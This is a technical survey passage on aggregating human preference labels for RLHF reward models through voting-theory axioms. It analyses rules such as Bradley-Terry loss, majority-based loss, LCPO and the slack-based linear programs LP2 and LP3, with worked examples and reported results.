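Xiao and colleagues' analysis minimises the same loss as Ge and colleagues' but differs in which rewards it allows, although Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to their analysis being about the maximum-likelihood estimate. With free rewards, the reward of c\* can rise above its rivals' without any other reward changing. With a linear reward, raising c\* requires changing the weights, which also raises at least one of the outer candidates.

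The two settings agree when there are few enough candidates for the features to produce every possible combination of reward differences, as Hollender and Kraiczy point out for three candidates in the plane. Xiao and colleagues call their approach cleaner than the more complex linear rule that Ge and colleagues designed to regain PO. It is simpler, but free rewards don't give scores to responses outside the data, which a reward model is meant to do.

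Xiao and colleagues also say that the linear version fails their other axioms, although Ge and colleagues prove this only for PO. Condorcet consistency does fail if its definition has no feasibility condition, because no linear reward can rank c\* first.

Majority consistency can fail as well. In one example, candidates x and y are almost together, at (4.001, −1.01) and (4, −1), and three others are at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Two voters have weights (20, 1), two have (−1, −6) and one has (−1, 1). Four of the five voters rank x first, all but the last. But the majorities among the other three candidates form a cycle, which keeps θ short, and the best θ, about (1.12, 0.18), ranks y just above x.

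### Does one label per pair explain RLHF's success?

Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works well despite violating so many axioms because developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. If exactly one person judges each pair, w(a,b) is always 0 or 1, and the ordinary loss is the same as the majority-based loss. With free rewards, this loss therefore satisfies PMC and Condorcet consistency (Theorem 3.3).

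The theorem still holds, with the same caveat that a minimum may not exist, but the "majority" on each pair is now one person. The theorem guarantees that the fit follows the labels, which may not match what most people prefer.

The five-voter profile shows how large the difference can be. If a randomly chosen voter judges each of the three pairs, the label agrees with the majority 60% of the time for a over b and for a over c, and 100% of the time for b over c.

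| Labels collected | Chance | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| a over b, a over c, b over c | 36% | a b c |
| b over a, a over c, b over c | 24% | b a c |
| b over a, c over a, b over c | 16% | b c a |
| a over b, c over a, b over c | 24% | three-way tie |

The fit satisfies PMC for the labels in every row, but it recovers the population's majority ranking only 36% of the time, and it ranks b first slightly more often than a.

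Averaging over many labels does not help, because a candidate's expected number of wins is the sum of its vote shares, which is its Borda score. In related work on image classification, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) show in *Same Target, Different Basins* that drawing one annotator's label per image at the start of each training pass gives the same expected loss as training on the full label distribution. The Bradley-Terry loss has the same property, since it is linear in the vote shares.

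Dong and colleagues' analysis implies that a real reward model averages labels across responses that its embedding cannot distinguish. So even if each pair has a single label, the model may effectively learn from shares between 0 and 1, in which case the argument for PMC no longer applies.

The theorem also requires a label for every pair of responses. Xiao and colleagues support this assumption by quoting OpenAI's 2022 description of its labelling process, in which a labeller ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. They add that they know of no requirement for a strict ranking, so one labeller's choices could form a cycle, but a ranking cannot contain a cycle. If one labeller ranks all the responses to a prompt, PMC requires the reward to match that ranking, and any method that fits its training labels perfectly would also match it.

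Some datasets have several labels per pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts multiple annotators' votes from the HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and MultiPref datasets into vote shares.

The result therefore shows that when each pair has a single label, the ordinary loss does not have to handle conflicting votes. It does not show that RLHF follows majority opinion, and it is weak evidence about why RLHF works. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with the axioms "largely incidental" and attribute it to the cost of labels.

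### Majority votes before fitting

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments collect several labels for each pair, take a majority vote before fitting, and treat the minority's votes as noise. This preprocessing turns the ordinary loss into the majority-based loss. It therefore changes the voting rule from Borda's to Copeland's, even when developers regard it as a way to clean data.

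*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes majority voting as a standard way to combine annotators' labels, sometimes with more weight given to annotators who seem reliable. Soft labels instead record the share of annotators who chose each option. They preserve real disagreement and have improved predictions in several settings.

The majority of annotators may disagree with the majority of the population. If 60% of people prefer a to b, a majority vote of three random annotators also favors a 65% of the time, and a vote of five does so 68% of the time. In a large population with the same vote shares as the five-voter profile, b has more expected wins than a with panels of three (1.35 to 1.30), but a has more with panels of five (1.37 to 1.32). If the reward model averages over many similar cases, it would still rank b first with three labels per pair.

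Using more annotators brings the result closer to the population's Copeland ranking, but it also costs more. Xiao and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it needs many more annotators and much more data.

### Differentiable substitutes

Another approach replaces the loss itself, so that developers can train on individual votes without counting majorities beforehand. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose smooth losses meant to reproduce Copeland's and Kemeny's rules. Let Δ be the reward of the response that a voter chose minus the reward of the one that the voter rejected. Their two losses for that vote are:

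- Soft Copeland: −tanh[k(σ(Δ/τ) − 1/2)] + (λ/2)Δ²
- Soft Kemeny: σ(−Δ/τ)

The settings k and τ control how sharply each loss changes as Δ passes zero, and λ penalises large gaps.

As τ shrinks, the Soft Kemeny loss approaches 1 for each vote that the reward reverses and 0 for each vote that it respects. The total loss therefore approaches the number of reversed votes, which the Kemeny rule minimises. An and colleagues prove that the limiting ranking reverses the fewest votes of any ranking the reward model can produce. With free rewards, the resulting rule satisfies PMC, Condorcet consistency and PO. With linear rewards it still satisfies PMC, but Ge and colleagues show that the linear Kemeny rule violates PO.

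The case for Soft Copeland is incomplete. An and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers one pair at a time and shows that the best reward gap favours the majority's choice, which is also true of the ordinary loss. Their Theorem 2 shows that a smooth score approaches the number of rivals a candidate outranks under the learned reward. This holds for any ranking the model learns, so the theorem does not connect that ranking to the voters' majorities.

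The sharp limit of Soft Copeland is Kemeny's rule. Without the penalty, each vote adds −1 if the reward respects it and 1 if the reward reverses it, so the ranking with the fewest reversals again has the lowest total. A large penalty keeps the gaps small, where the tanh curve is almost straight, so the fit ranks by Borda score. In the five-voter profile, the ranking would change from b a c to a b c as the penalty weakens and the curve sharpens.

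Copeland's and Kemeny's rules can disagree when the majorities form a cycle. Suppose a beats b and c, b beats c and d, c beats d, and d beats a. The majority for d over a is 80%, and every other majority is 55%. Copeland's rule ranks a above d, with two wins to one. Kemeny's rule picks a ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes, and every such ranking puts d above a. Reversing the 80% majority would raise the share of contradicted votes on that pair by 60 percentage points, while reversing two of the 55% majorities adds only 10 points on each pair.

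An and colleagues tested the losses on synthetic preferences over five, seven or nine candidates, with an unconstrained reward for each candidate. They report that Soft Copeland reliably found the Copeland winner when the majority structure was stable, and that Soft Kemeny came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than the ordinary loss did. But Copeland's and Kemeny's rules choose the same winner whenever a Condorcet winner exists, so success in those cases does not show which of the two rules Soft Copeland follows. The experiments included no language models or human data.

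Both losses are harder to minimise than the ordinary one because they are not convex. The Soft Kemeny loss is nearly flat when the model confidently orders a pair, whether correctly or not. An and colleagues present this as an advantage for correctly ordered pairs, but it also means training may barely correct a large mistake. Counting the majorities first and then using the logistic loss avoids this problem but requires several labels for each pair.

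The table compares the ordinary loss with the majority-based loss, assuming complete comparisons, no tied votes and no limit on the rewards or weights. It shows the ordinary loss with free rewards. With linear rewards, the ordinary loss also fails PO.

| | Ordinary loss, free rewards | Majority-based loss, free rewards | Majority-based loss, linear rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking follows | Borda score | Copeland score | Neither score in general |
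| Pareto optimality | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pairwise majority consistency | No | Yes | Yes, if the PMC ranking is feasible |
| Condorcet consistency | No | Yes | No |
| Majority consistency | No | Yes | No |

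## Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality

Every linear rule that uses only the majority relation violates Pareto optimality (PO) on some profile. A rule that satisfies both PO and pairwise majority consistency (PMC) must therefore also use information about which preferences are unanimous. Ge and colleagues designed such a rule, called leximax Copeland subject to PO (LCPO). It fills the ranking from the top and does not minimise a loss. Each position goes to the candidate with the highest Copeland score among those that a linear reward can place there without reversing a unanimous preference.

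### The procedure

LCPO starts by computing every candidate's Copeland score and listing the pairs on which all voters agree. It then repeats three steps for each position, from first to last:

1. Take the unplaced candidate with the highest Copeland score, using a fixed order to break ties.
2. Check whether some parameter vector θ keeps the placed candidates in their order, puts this candidate next and all the other unplaced candidates below it, and respects every unanimous preference.
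3. If such a θ exists, fix the candidate in this position. Otherwise, try the candidate with the next-highest score.

The check is a linear program. Suppose the rule has already placed c₁ to c_k and is now testing c. The program looks for a θ whose rewards r satisfy:

- r(c₁) ≥ r(c₂) + 1, r(c₂) ≥ r(c₃) + 1, and so on down to r(c_k) ≥ r(c) + 1
- r(c) ≥ r(e) + 1 for every other unplaced candidate e
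- r(u) ≥ r(v) + 1 for every pair in which all voters prefer u to v

A linear program cannot contain a strict inequality, so each constraint requires a gap of at least 1 instead. This excludes nothing, because multiplying θ by a large enough number widens any positive gap to at least 1. With m candidates, the first two lines always contain m − 1 constraints in total.

The rule never has to undo a choice. A θ that passes the test for one position also ranks the remaining candidates (after a tiny adjustment, if it leaves ties), so the one it ranks next will pass the test for the next position. At least one candidate passes for the first position, because Ge and colleagues assume that every ballot is feasible, and so the top candidate on any voter's ballot passes. The rule solves at most m programs for the first position, m − 1 for the second and so on, or m(m + 1)/2 in all. If the first candidate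 it tries always passes, it solves only m programs.

### Two worked examples

LCPO easily ranks the six candidates on which the Bradley-Terry loss failed. The majority ranks them a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, so their Copeland scores run from 5 down to 0. The only unanimous preference is for c′ over c. The weights (δ/2, 1) produce the majority's ranking, so every candidate passes on the first attempt and LCPO outputs that ranking after solving six programs. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, multiplying those weights by 40 gives θ = (10, 40) and rewards of 60, 59, 50, 49, 1 and 0, which meet all the constraints.

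The example with seven candidates and three features is harder, because no linear reward can produce the Copeland ranking. The candidate c\* is at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4). The candidates p1, p2 and p3 each have a single 1 among their features, and n1, n2 and n3 are their negatives. The voters' weights are again (1, 0.2, 0.1), (0.2, 1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1, 1). The majority ranking, which is also the Copeland ranking, is c\* > p1 > p2 > p3 > n3 > n2 > n1.

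LCPO tries c\* first and finds no suitable θ. It then tries p1, which passes because the first voter ranks it first. For second place, c\* has the highest score of the unplaced candidates, and it now passes. The other five follow in order of their scores, so the output is p1 c\* p2 p3 n3 n2 n1, which is the first voter's ballot. This ranking contradicts the majority on one pair, p1 and c\*. Every feasible ranking contradicts the majority on at least one pair, because each puts some candidate above c\*.

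Unanimous preferences can change LCPO's outcome even when the majorities stay the same. In the earlier nine-candidate construction, c\* has the highest Copeland score but again cannot come first, and p1 and p2 tie for the next highest. In the profile where all five voters prefer c\* to p2, the constraint r(c\*) ≥ r(p2) + 1 prevents p2 from coming first, so LCPO ranks p1 first. In the profile where all five prefer c\* to p1, LCPO ranks p2 first.

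### Why it satisfies four axioms

PO holds by construction, because every test includes all the unanimous preferences.

To see that LCPO satisfies PMC, suppose a PMC ranking is feasible. This ranking is also the Copeland ranking, so LCPO tries the candidates in that order. The ranking also respects every unanimous preference. A θ that produces it therefore passes every test, and LCPO outputs the ranking.

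To check majority consistency, suppose more than half of the voters rank a first. Then a beats every other candidate and has the highest Copeland score, so the rule first tries to put a on top. Any ballot with a on top is feasible and respects the unanimous preferences, so the rule ranks a first.

To show winner monotonicity, suppose LCPO ranks a first and one voter then moves a up their ballot. This cannot lower a's Copeland score or raise any rival's, so any candidate the rule now tries before a is one it also tried and rejected before the change.

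Those candidates still fail, because moving a up removes no unanimous preference, so the tests keep all their earlier constraints. Pairs without a are unaffected, and pairs that unanimously favour a still do. No candidate was unanimously preferred to a, since PO would then have kept a out of first place. Any new constraint requires a to outrank some other candidate, which a ranking with a on top already satisfies. So a still passes and stays first.

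### When the Condorcet winner cannot come first

LCPO does not satisfy Condorcet consistency. In the seven-candidate example, it leaves the Condorcet winner, c\*, in second place.

Condorcet consistency conflicts with PO even with a feasibility condition like the one in PMC, under which the rule must rank the Condorcet winner first only if some linear reward can do so. We can see this by replacing n1, n2 and n3 in the example with q, a near-copy of p3 at (−0.05, −0.05, 0.95). The same three voters still make c\* the Condorcet winner. A linear reward can now rank it first, since θ = (−1, −1, −1) gives c\* a reward of −0.75, q −0.85 and the other three −1 each.

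Let T be the sum of the three weights in θ. The reward of c\* is T/4, and the rewards of p1, p2 and p3 are the three weights. If c\* comes first, T/4 exceeds every weight and therefore their average, T/3, so T must be negative. But all three voters prefer p3 to q, and r(p3) − r(q) = 0.05T, so respecting that preference requires T to be positive. Therefore, no linear rule can both rank c\* first and respect the unanimous preference. LCPO respects the unanimous preference and outputs p1 c\* p2 p3 q.

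### Other adapted rules

LCPO combines two general methods. "Leximax" fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the feasible candidate with the best score, and it can use any score. "Subject to PO" excludes rankings that reverse a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues tried these methods on other classical rules, partly because LCPO fails separability. They show this failure with seven candidates on seven separate axes, which makes every ranking feasible. LCPO then coincides with Copeland's rule, so the earlier seven-candidate counterexample applies to LCPO too.

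The linear Kemeny rule chooses the feasible ranking that reverses the fewest individual preferences. It satisfies pairwise majority consistency and separability for the same reasons as the ordinary Kemeny rule, but it violates Pareto optimality.

The counterexample has 20 candidates, seven features and six voters. Candidates 1 and 2 form a pair, and the rest form six groups of three. All the voters rank the groups in the same order, with the pair on top. Within the pair, candidate 1 outranks candidate 2 exactly when θ₁ > θ₂. The first group of three is in its standard order when θ₂ > θ₃, the next when θ₃ > θ₄, and so on to the last, when θ₇ > θ₁. These seven inequalities form a cycle, so every ranking violates at least one.

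All six voters prefer candidate 1 to candidate 2, and each voter reverses a different group of three. Reversing a group adds three disagreements with each of five voters and removes three with the sixth, a net increase of 12. Reversing candidates 1 and 2 adds one disagreement with each of the six voters, an increase of only 6. The linear Kemeny rule therefore ranks candidate 2 first even though every voter ranks candidate 1 first, which violates both majority consistency and PO.

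On the same profile, LCPO places candidates 1 to 17 in their standard order and reverses only the last group. This produces 30 reversed preferences in total, compared with 24 for linear Kemeny. Because LCPO fills the top positions first, conflicts that no linear reward can resolve tend to fall lower in the ranking. This priority makes sense for training a language model, which should learn to produce the best responses.

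Excluding rankings that violate PO fixes the linear Kemeny rule's failure on this profile but makes the rule violate separability. All six ballots now tie with 30 reversals each. Suppose the tie-break selects the first voter's ballot. In a second group of three voters, two submit that same ballot and one submits the standard order with candidates 1 and 2 swapped. The first voter's ballot wins there too. When the groups merge, the preference for candidate 1 over candidate 2 is no longer unanimous, so PO no longer requires the winning ranking to place candidate 1 above candidate 2. The first voter's ballot now has 34 reversals, while the standard order with candidates 1 and 2 swapped has 32 and wins. Eight of the nine voters rank candidate 1 first, so the rule still fails majority consistency.

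Leximax plurality fills the positions in order of first-place votes. It satisfies majority consistency, winner monotonicity and separability. The candidate with the most first-place votes always comes first, because at least one feasible ballot ranks it first, and first-place counts add when groups of voters merge. But the rule ignores everything below first place on each ballot. If a single voter submits either a b c or a c b, then b and c both have zero first-place votes, so the tie-break orders them the same way in both cases and reverses a unanimous preference in one. With thousands of candidate responses and a handful of voters, nearly all the candidates would tie.

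Both linear versions of the Kemeny rule keep winner monotonicity, for the same reason as the ordinary rule.

| Axiom | LCPO | Linear Kemeny | Linear Kemeny subject to PO | Leximax plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Pairwise majority consistency, if feasible | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority consistency | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Winner monotonicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
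| Ranking separability | No | Yes | No | Yes |

LCPO is also faster than the Kemeny rules. It runs in polynomial time, whereas the only algorithm Ge and colleagues give for linear Kemeny is a brute-force search through the possible rankings, which takes exponential time.

### Limits in practice

Nasipuri and colleagues point out that if no θ respects all the unanimous preferences, LCPO cannot fill even the first position and returns nothing. This happens with the three answers of different lengths if the only voter likes the medium one best. However, one feasible ballot is enough for the rule to run, which is a weaker assumption than Ge and colleagues make. Developers can check in advance whether a suitable θ exists by solving a single linear program that contains only the unanimous pairs. Majority consistency needs slightly more, namely a feasible ballot that puts the majority's favourite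 first.

LCPO runs in polynomial time but can still be slow. With 2,000 candidates and 768 features, as in Nasipuri and colleagues' experiment on real data, it might need to solve about two million programs, each with 768 unknowns and at least 1,999 constraints. Nasipuri and colleagues instead solve one larger program that allows small departures from a linear reward. Ge and colleagues ran no experiments with LCPO and say they did not set out to outperform existing methods.

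LCPO also does not specify how far apart the rewards should be. In the six-candidate example, θ = (10, 40) puts a ahead of a′ by 1. Reinforcement learning with β = 5 would then multiply the odds of a against a′ by 148. That gap comes from the program's arbitrary margin and does not measure the voters' support. Developers would have to choose a scale separately.

The order of new responses is just as uncertain. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that guarantees should extend to responses outside the training data, but LCPO's do not. In the six-candidate example, LCPO permits θ = (40, 100) as well as (10, 40), since both pass the same tests. Suppose the voters' weights are (0.25, 1) for the majority and (−1, 0) for the minority, and a new response is at (−1, 0.3). All five voters prefer it to c, whose reward is 0. Its reward is 2 with θ = (10, 40) but −10 with θ = (40, 100), which puts it below c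 despite the voters' unanimous preference.

### Estimating the majorities and unanimous pairs

LCPO needs only the majority preference on every pair and a list of all the unanimous pairs, not complete ballots. Ge and colleagues suggest two ways to obtain these from fewer comparisons. Developers could estimate them from a sample of voters, or they could fit a parameter vector to each voter's answers, use it to predict that voter's full ranking, and run the rule on the predictions. Earlier projects on ethical decisions and participatory governance used the second approach with other voting rules.

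Sampling works well for clear majorities but poorly for close ones. If 52% of a population prefer a to b, it takes about 1,700 answers to identify the majority with 95% confidence. Unanimity is harder still to establish, because a sample can't prove it. When 1% of voters disagree, a sample of 100 contains no dissenter about 37% of the time. Wrongly treating a preference as unanimous adds a constraint that some voters' ballots violate, and enough of these constraints could leave the program with no solution. Predicting full rankings avoids estimating every pair separately, but each voter must answer enough questions to determine their weights, which is demanding with hundreds of features.

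In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge and colleagues propose a method for sparse feedback that estimates the population's average weights from one answer per voter. For each voter, the developer picks a random direction q and shows two responses whose features differ in that direction. The developer records q if the voter prefers the response farther along q, and records zero otherwise.

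When voters' weights v are scaled to length 1, their records over many random directions average about 0.4/√d times v. Dividing the average of all the records by 0.4/√d therefore gives the estimate. The number of voters needed is proportional to d/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error requires four times as many voters.

The resulting reward respects unanimous preferences but not always majority preferences, so it can't replace LCPO. But LCPO depends only on the shares w(a,b), and each share is an average of single answers, so in principle LCPO also needs only one answer per voter, provided that enough people judge each pair.

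We cannot learn how people's preferences are spread from a single answer per voter. Suppose half of a population has weights close to v and the other half has weights close to −v. Every comparison then splits evenly, whatever v is. A response at right angles to v leaves everyone almost indifferent, while a response along v pleases one half and displeases the other. No rule based on the shares w(a,b), including LCPO, can distinguish between the two.

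Ge and colleagues prove that two answers per voter determine the entire distribution of weights. Developers could then penalise divisive responses, for example by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation of voters' rewards from the average reward. Estimating that spread takes a number of voters roughly proportional to d, but finer details need many more. For the third moment, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, their bound grows as d² with three answers per voter and as about d¹¹ with two. One answer per voter is also enough to determine the distribution if it records whether the voter has a strong preference, for almost any definition of "strong", though Ge and colleagues give no bound on the number of voters in this case.

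All these results rely on pairs of responses that differ in whatever direction the developer chooses. Ge and colleagues consider generating such pairs an engineering challenge and leave open what developers can learn from a more limited set of comparisons.

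## Relaxing linearity and counting the violations

LCPO returns nothing when no linear reward agrees with every unanimous preference. Nasipuri and colleagues avoid this by letting each candidate's reward depart from the linear formula, then finding the smallest total departure that satisfies the axioms. They also appear to be the only ones who have counted how often fitted linear rewards reverse real people's preferences.

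### Slack on top of a linear reward

In their model, candidate c receives the reward

r(c) = ⟨θ, x_c⟩ + ε_c

where ε_c is a separate correction for that candidate, called its slack. Take the three answers of lengths 0, 1 and 2, which no linear reward can rank with the medium one first. With θ = 1, their linear rewards are 0, 1 and 2. A slack of 1.001 for the medium answer raises its reward to 2.001 and puts it on top.

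Enough slack can produce any ranking, whatever the features, so the aim is to use as little as possible. A linear program called LP1 minimises the total slack, Σ|ε_c|, under these constraints:

- On every unanimous pair, the preferred candidate must lead by at least a margin η.
- If the majorities contain no cycle, the same applies to every majority pair.
- Every weight in θ must lie between −1 and 1.

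The last constraint fixes the scale of θ. Without it, any linear reward that produces the ranking could be scaled up until it needed no slack.

LP1 satisfies PO and PMC by construction, but a single cycle anywhere removes all the majority constraints. In the earlier profile, d beats every rival while a, b and c form a cycle. No pair is unanimous, so LP1 has no reward gaps to enforce. If the only feature has values 0, 1 and 2 for a, b and c, and 1.5 for d, then LP1 needs no slack and its reward never puts d alone in first place, although d is the Condorcet winner.

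LP2 sorts the candidates by their number of majority defeats, fewest first, and drops only the majority pairs that contradict this order. The dropped pairs form a feedback arc set, which means the remaining pairs contain no cycle.

A unanimous pair always survives, for the same reason that Copeland's rule satisfies PO. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so it comes first and all its pairs survive. LP2's reward, slack included, therefore satisfies PO, PMC, Condorcet consistency and majority consistency on every profile, without assuming that voters' rankings are feasible. LP2 is also a single program, whereas LCPO requires a long series of them. For 2,000 candidates and 768 features, LP2 has 4,768 unknowns.

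### Why the slack cannot be deployed

Each slack corrects the score of one candidate, and no formula extends it to others. Developers can therefore score a new response only by applying θ to its features, and scores based on θ alone may violate the axioms.

Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with one feature and one voter, who ranks the candidates c3, c2, c4, c1. With a margin of 1, the smallest total slack is 3.03, which occurs at θ = −1/62.

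| Candidate | Feature | Linear reward | Slack | Reward with slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | −3 | 0.05 | −2.02 | −1.97 |
| c2 | −2 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| c3 | −1 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| c4 | 60 | −0.97 | 0 | −0.97 |

The last column matches the voter's ranking. The linear rewards alone rank the candidates c1, c2, c3, c4, which reverses four of the six pairs. Any positive θ would rank them c4, c3, c2, c1 and reverse only two pairs, but it would need more slack (a total of 4.95 at θ = 1/63, for example). The negative θ needs less slack because it puts the outlier c4 well below c2 and c3, as the voter wants.

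To find a better θ, Nasipuri and colleagues add a penalty for the linear part's errors. They start with an integer program that adds λ to the objective for each constrained pair whose linear gap is below η. A large enough λ minimises the number of such pairs, but integer programs can be very slow to solve. LP3 is a faster substitute that penalises the size of each shortfall. It minimises

Σ|ε_c| + λ Σ max(0, η − ⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩)

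where the second sum runs over the constrained pairs, with a the preferred candidate. Setting λ to zero gives LP2.

In the four-candidate example, LP3 reverses four pairs for every λ because both parts of its objective are smallest at θ = −1/62. The shortfalls add up to 5.10 there and 6.89 at θ = 1/63. The paper reports that LP3 switches to the better ranking when λ is 30, but this does not follow from the formula. The integer program does switch once λ is slightly above 30, but it moves to θ = 1, with a total slack of 64, because it counts any gap below the margin as an error.

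LP3's penalty is a hinge loss that counts each majority pair once. As λ grows, LP3 comes close to a version of Ge and colleagues' majority-based loss that limits the weights and leaves out the conflicting pairs.

### How much slack the axioms can require

If θ is zero, the slack alone must produce the ranking. The total slack is smallest when the rewards are spaced η apart around zero, which gives η⌊m²/4⌋ for m candidates (the brackets mean rounding down). This total is an upper bound on the optimal value of LP2. In the four-candidate example, the bound is 4, and using the feature reduces the total to 3.03.

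LP3 may accept more slack in exchange for a better θ. Nasipuri and colleagues prove that its total never exceeds the smaller of

η⌊m²/4⌋ + λη|P| and (η + Δ√d)⌊m²/4⌋

Here |P| is the number of constrained pairs, d is the number of features, and Δ is the largest distance between the two feature vectors in a constrained pair. Only the expression on the left grows with λ, so the bound eventually levels off.

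They also show that, for any number of candidates and features, some profile needs at least half of η⌊m²/4⌋. In that profile, all the voters agree on everything, but the candidates are so close together that no permitted θ can separate any two by more than η/2.

LP2's total slack is meaningful only relative to the margin η, because halving η lets developers halve θ and every slack without changing the ranking. A margin of about 1/m² keeps the total below a constant, however many candidates there are, but this bound is less reassuring than it sounds because it depends on the choice of η.

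### Testing whether a linear reward would do

Some profiles need slack even though a linear reward can order every constrained pair correctly. The reason is the margin. Nasipuri and colleagues define the best attainable margin as

κ = max over θ of min over constrained pairs of ⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩

with every weight again between −1 and 1. The profile is linearly realisable exactly when κ is positive, and the slack is then zero exactly when η is at most κ. For answers of lengths 0, 1 and 2 and a voter who prefers shorter ones, κ is 1. A margin of 2 would require slack although θ = −1 produces the right ranking.

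A different test needs no margin. The profile is not realisable exactly when some weights μ_ab, none negative and not all zero, satisfy

Σ μ_ab (x_a − x_b) = 0

If a linear reward ordered every pair correctly, every gap ⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩ would be positive, and so would their weighted sum, but the equation makes that sum zero. The converse is Gordan's theorem, a standard result on linear inequalities. For a voter who likes the medium answer best, the difference between medium and short is 1 and between medium and long is −1. Equal weights cancel these differences, so no θ ranks medium above both.

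When majorities form a cycle, the result can depend on which pair LP2 drops. Suppose short beats medium, medium beats long and long beats short. Each answer loses once, so a tie-break decides their order. A linear reward can produce the ranking left after dropping long over short (short, medium, long), but not the one left after dropping short over medium (medium, long, short).

### Counts on synthetic and real rankings

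Nasipuri and colleagues compared LP2 and LP3 with a linear reward fitted by the Bradley-Terry loss. They removed the slack before counting violations, so the results concern θ alone.

The synthetic tests used random features and a random linear reward to produce a reference ranking. Voters' rankings came from a Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of the reference it reverses. A dispersion setting runs from 0, where every voter submits the reference, to 1, where all rankings are equally likely. With 11 voters, 50 candidates and 25 features, LP3 reversed the fewest pairs across the range, and Bradley-Terry's disadvantage grew with dispersion. With six candidates and five features, LP2 and LP3 reversed none, as expected when there are no more than d + 1 candidates in general position.

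In another test, raising λ from 0 to 200 steadily reduced LP3's total shortfall, but the number of reversed pairs did not fall at every step, because the program penalises the shortfall and not how many pairs are reversed.

The real rankings come from the Habermas Machine dataset, which Google DeepMind collected for research on AI-assisted deliberation. It holds 2,710 elections. In each, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written about a topic. Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 elections, turned each of the 2,000 statements, together with its question, into a 768-number embedding, and fitted one θ to all of them with a margin of 0.00001.

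| | Linear Bradley-Terry | LP2 | LP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All constrained pairs reversed | 17.51% | 1.59% | 1.39% |
| Unanimous pairs reversed | 2.24% | 0.65% | 0.44% |
| Other majority pairs reversed | 22.71% | 1.91% | 1.72% |
| Total slack | None | 0.00207 | 0.00249 |
| Solving time | 2,979 seconds | 309 seconds | 722 seconds |

Violations fall from 17.51% to 1.39%, a relative reduction of 92%. The paper calls this a "16.12% reduction", but the 16.12 is in percentage points. The difference between LP2 and LP3 is small compared with the standard deviations of about one percentage point.

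Based on the percentages, about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous. With six pairs per election, there were at most 3,000 pairs, so Bradley-Terry reversed about 17 unanimous preferences and LP3 about three. Bradley-Terry reversed an average of roughly one pair per election. Under LP3, at most about 8% of the elections can contain a reversal.

LP3 found a linear reward that reverses only 1.39% of the pairs, so the features did not make Bradley-Terry's much higher rate unavoidable. The loss may not fully explain that rate either. Nasipuri and colleagues minimised it with a general-purpose optimiser and stopped after at most 100 iterations, so they may not have reached the best fit. They also kept the weights between −1 and 1. Such a limit can cause reversals by itself, and it restricts a loss that favours wide gaps far more than a program that needs gaps of only 0.00001.

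The comparison also lacks a majority-based logistic loss. LP2 and LP3 count each pair once, in the direction of the majority, while the Bradley-Terry fit counts every vote. Much of the improvement may come from counting pairs by majority, which developers could do without any slack.

### Unanimous pairs with fewer features

Nasipuri and colleagues repeated the experiment with embeddings shortened by principal component analysis. LP3 still reversed fewer pairs overall, but Bradley-Terry now reversed fewer unanimous ones.

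| Features | All pairs, Bradley-Terry | All pairs, LP3 | Unanimous pairs, Bradley-Terry | Unanimous pairs, LP3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 25.71% | 23.48% | 8.34% | 9.26% |
| 200 | 24.40% | 22.12% | 6.70% | 8.44% |
| 250 | 23.91% | 20.60% | 6.29% | 8.04% |
| 500 | 20.50% | 13.31% | 3.34% | 5.07% |
| 768 | 17.51% | 1.39% | 2.24% | 0.44% |

The way the methods count votes explains this well. When two candidates have equal rewards, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes those rewards apart five times as strongly for a five-to-nothing vote as for a three-to-two vote. LP3 penalizes both pairs equally, so when no θ can satisfy every pair, it does not favor violating the narrow majority over the unanimous one.

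Ge and colleagues prove that every linear C1 rule violates PO on some profile. LP2 sorts candidates by majority defeats, so its constraints depend only on who wins each pair, and the same is true of LP3. With a fixed tie-break, the linear part of either program is therefore a linear C1 rule and violates PO on some profile. Nasipuri and colleagues say that LP2 loses nothing where LCPO applies. This is true of the reward with slack, but LCPO guarantees PO for the linear reward, which is the one developers would deploy.

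### What the counts leave out

Nasipuri and colleagues counted violations on the same statements they used to fit θ. The 1.39% therefore measures how closely 768 weights can fit known rankings, and gives little information about new responses.

Ranking four statements involves three independent reward differences, so the 500 questions contain 1,500. With features in general position, 768 weights could reproduce any rankings, even random ones, on 256 of those questions. The results at different sizes fit this explanation. LP3 reversed 14.5% of pairs on 100 questions and 13.3% on 500 when there was one weight for every three differences, and 22.8% and 20.6% when there was one for every six. The rate fell to 1.4% only when there was more than one weight for every two differences.

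A close fit like this can fail to hold on new data. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes reward models trained on human ratings of hypotheses. When the training data included every pair implied by the ratings, accuracy was near 90% in training but below 60% on test data. Those models were language models rather than linear programs, but Nasipuri and colleagues' data also include the pairs implied by each ranking. They could have tested for this problem on the 2,210 elections they did not sample.

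Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalise to new responses, new prompts and new annotators. The Habermas counts don't measure how well it does so. Five voters are also too few to establish unanimity, so people outside the sample would probably disagree with many of the "unanimous" preferences. No one trained a language model on the fitted rewards, so we do not know whether the reversals would have changed its answers. Before training one, developers would have to choose a scale for the rewards, as with LCPO, because a gap of 0.00001 would barely change the odds.

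Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide the nearest held-out evidence in *Diverging Preferences*. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct using MultiPref, where four annotators judged each pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, where three to five did. They then measured how often the rewards agreed with individual annotators on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

| Training labels | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
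|---|---|---|
| Majority vote for each pair | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Every annotator's vote | 64.8% | 67.8% |

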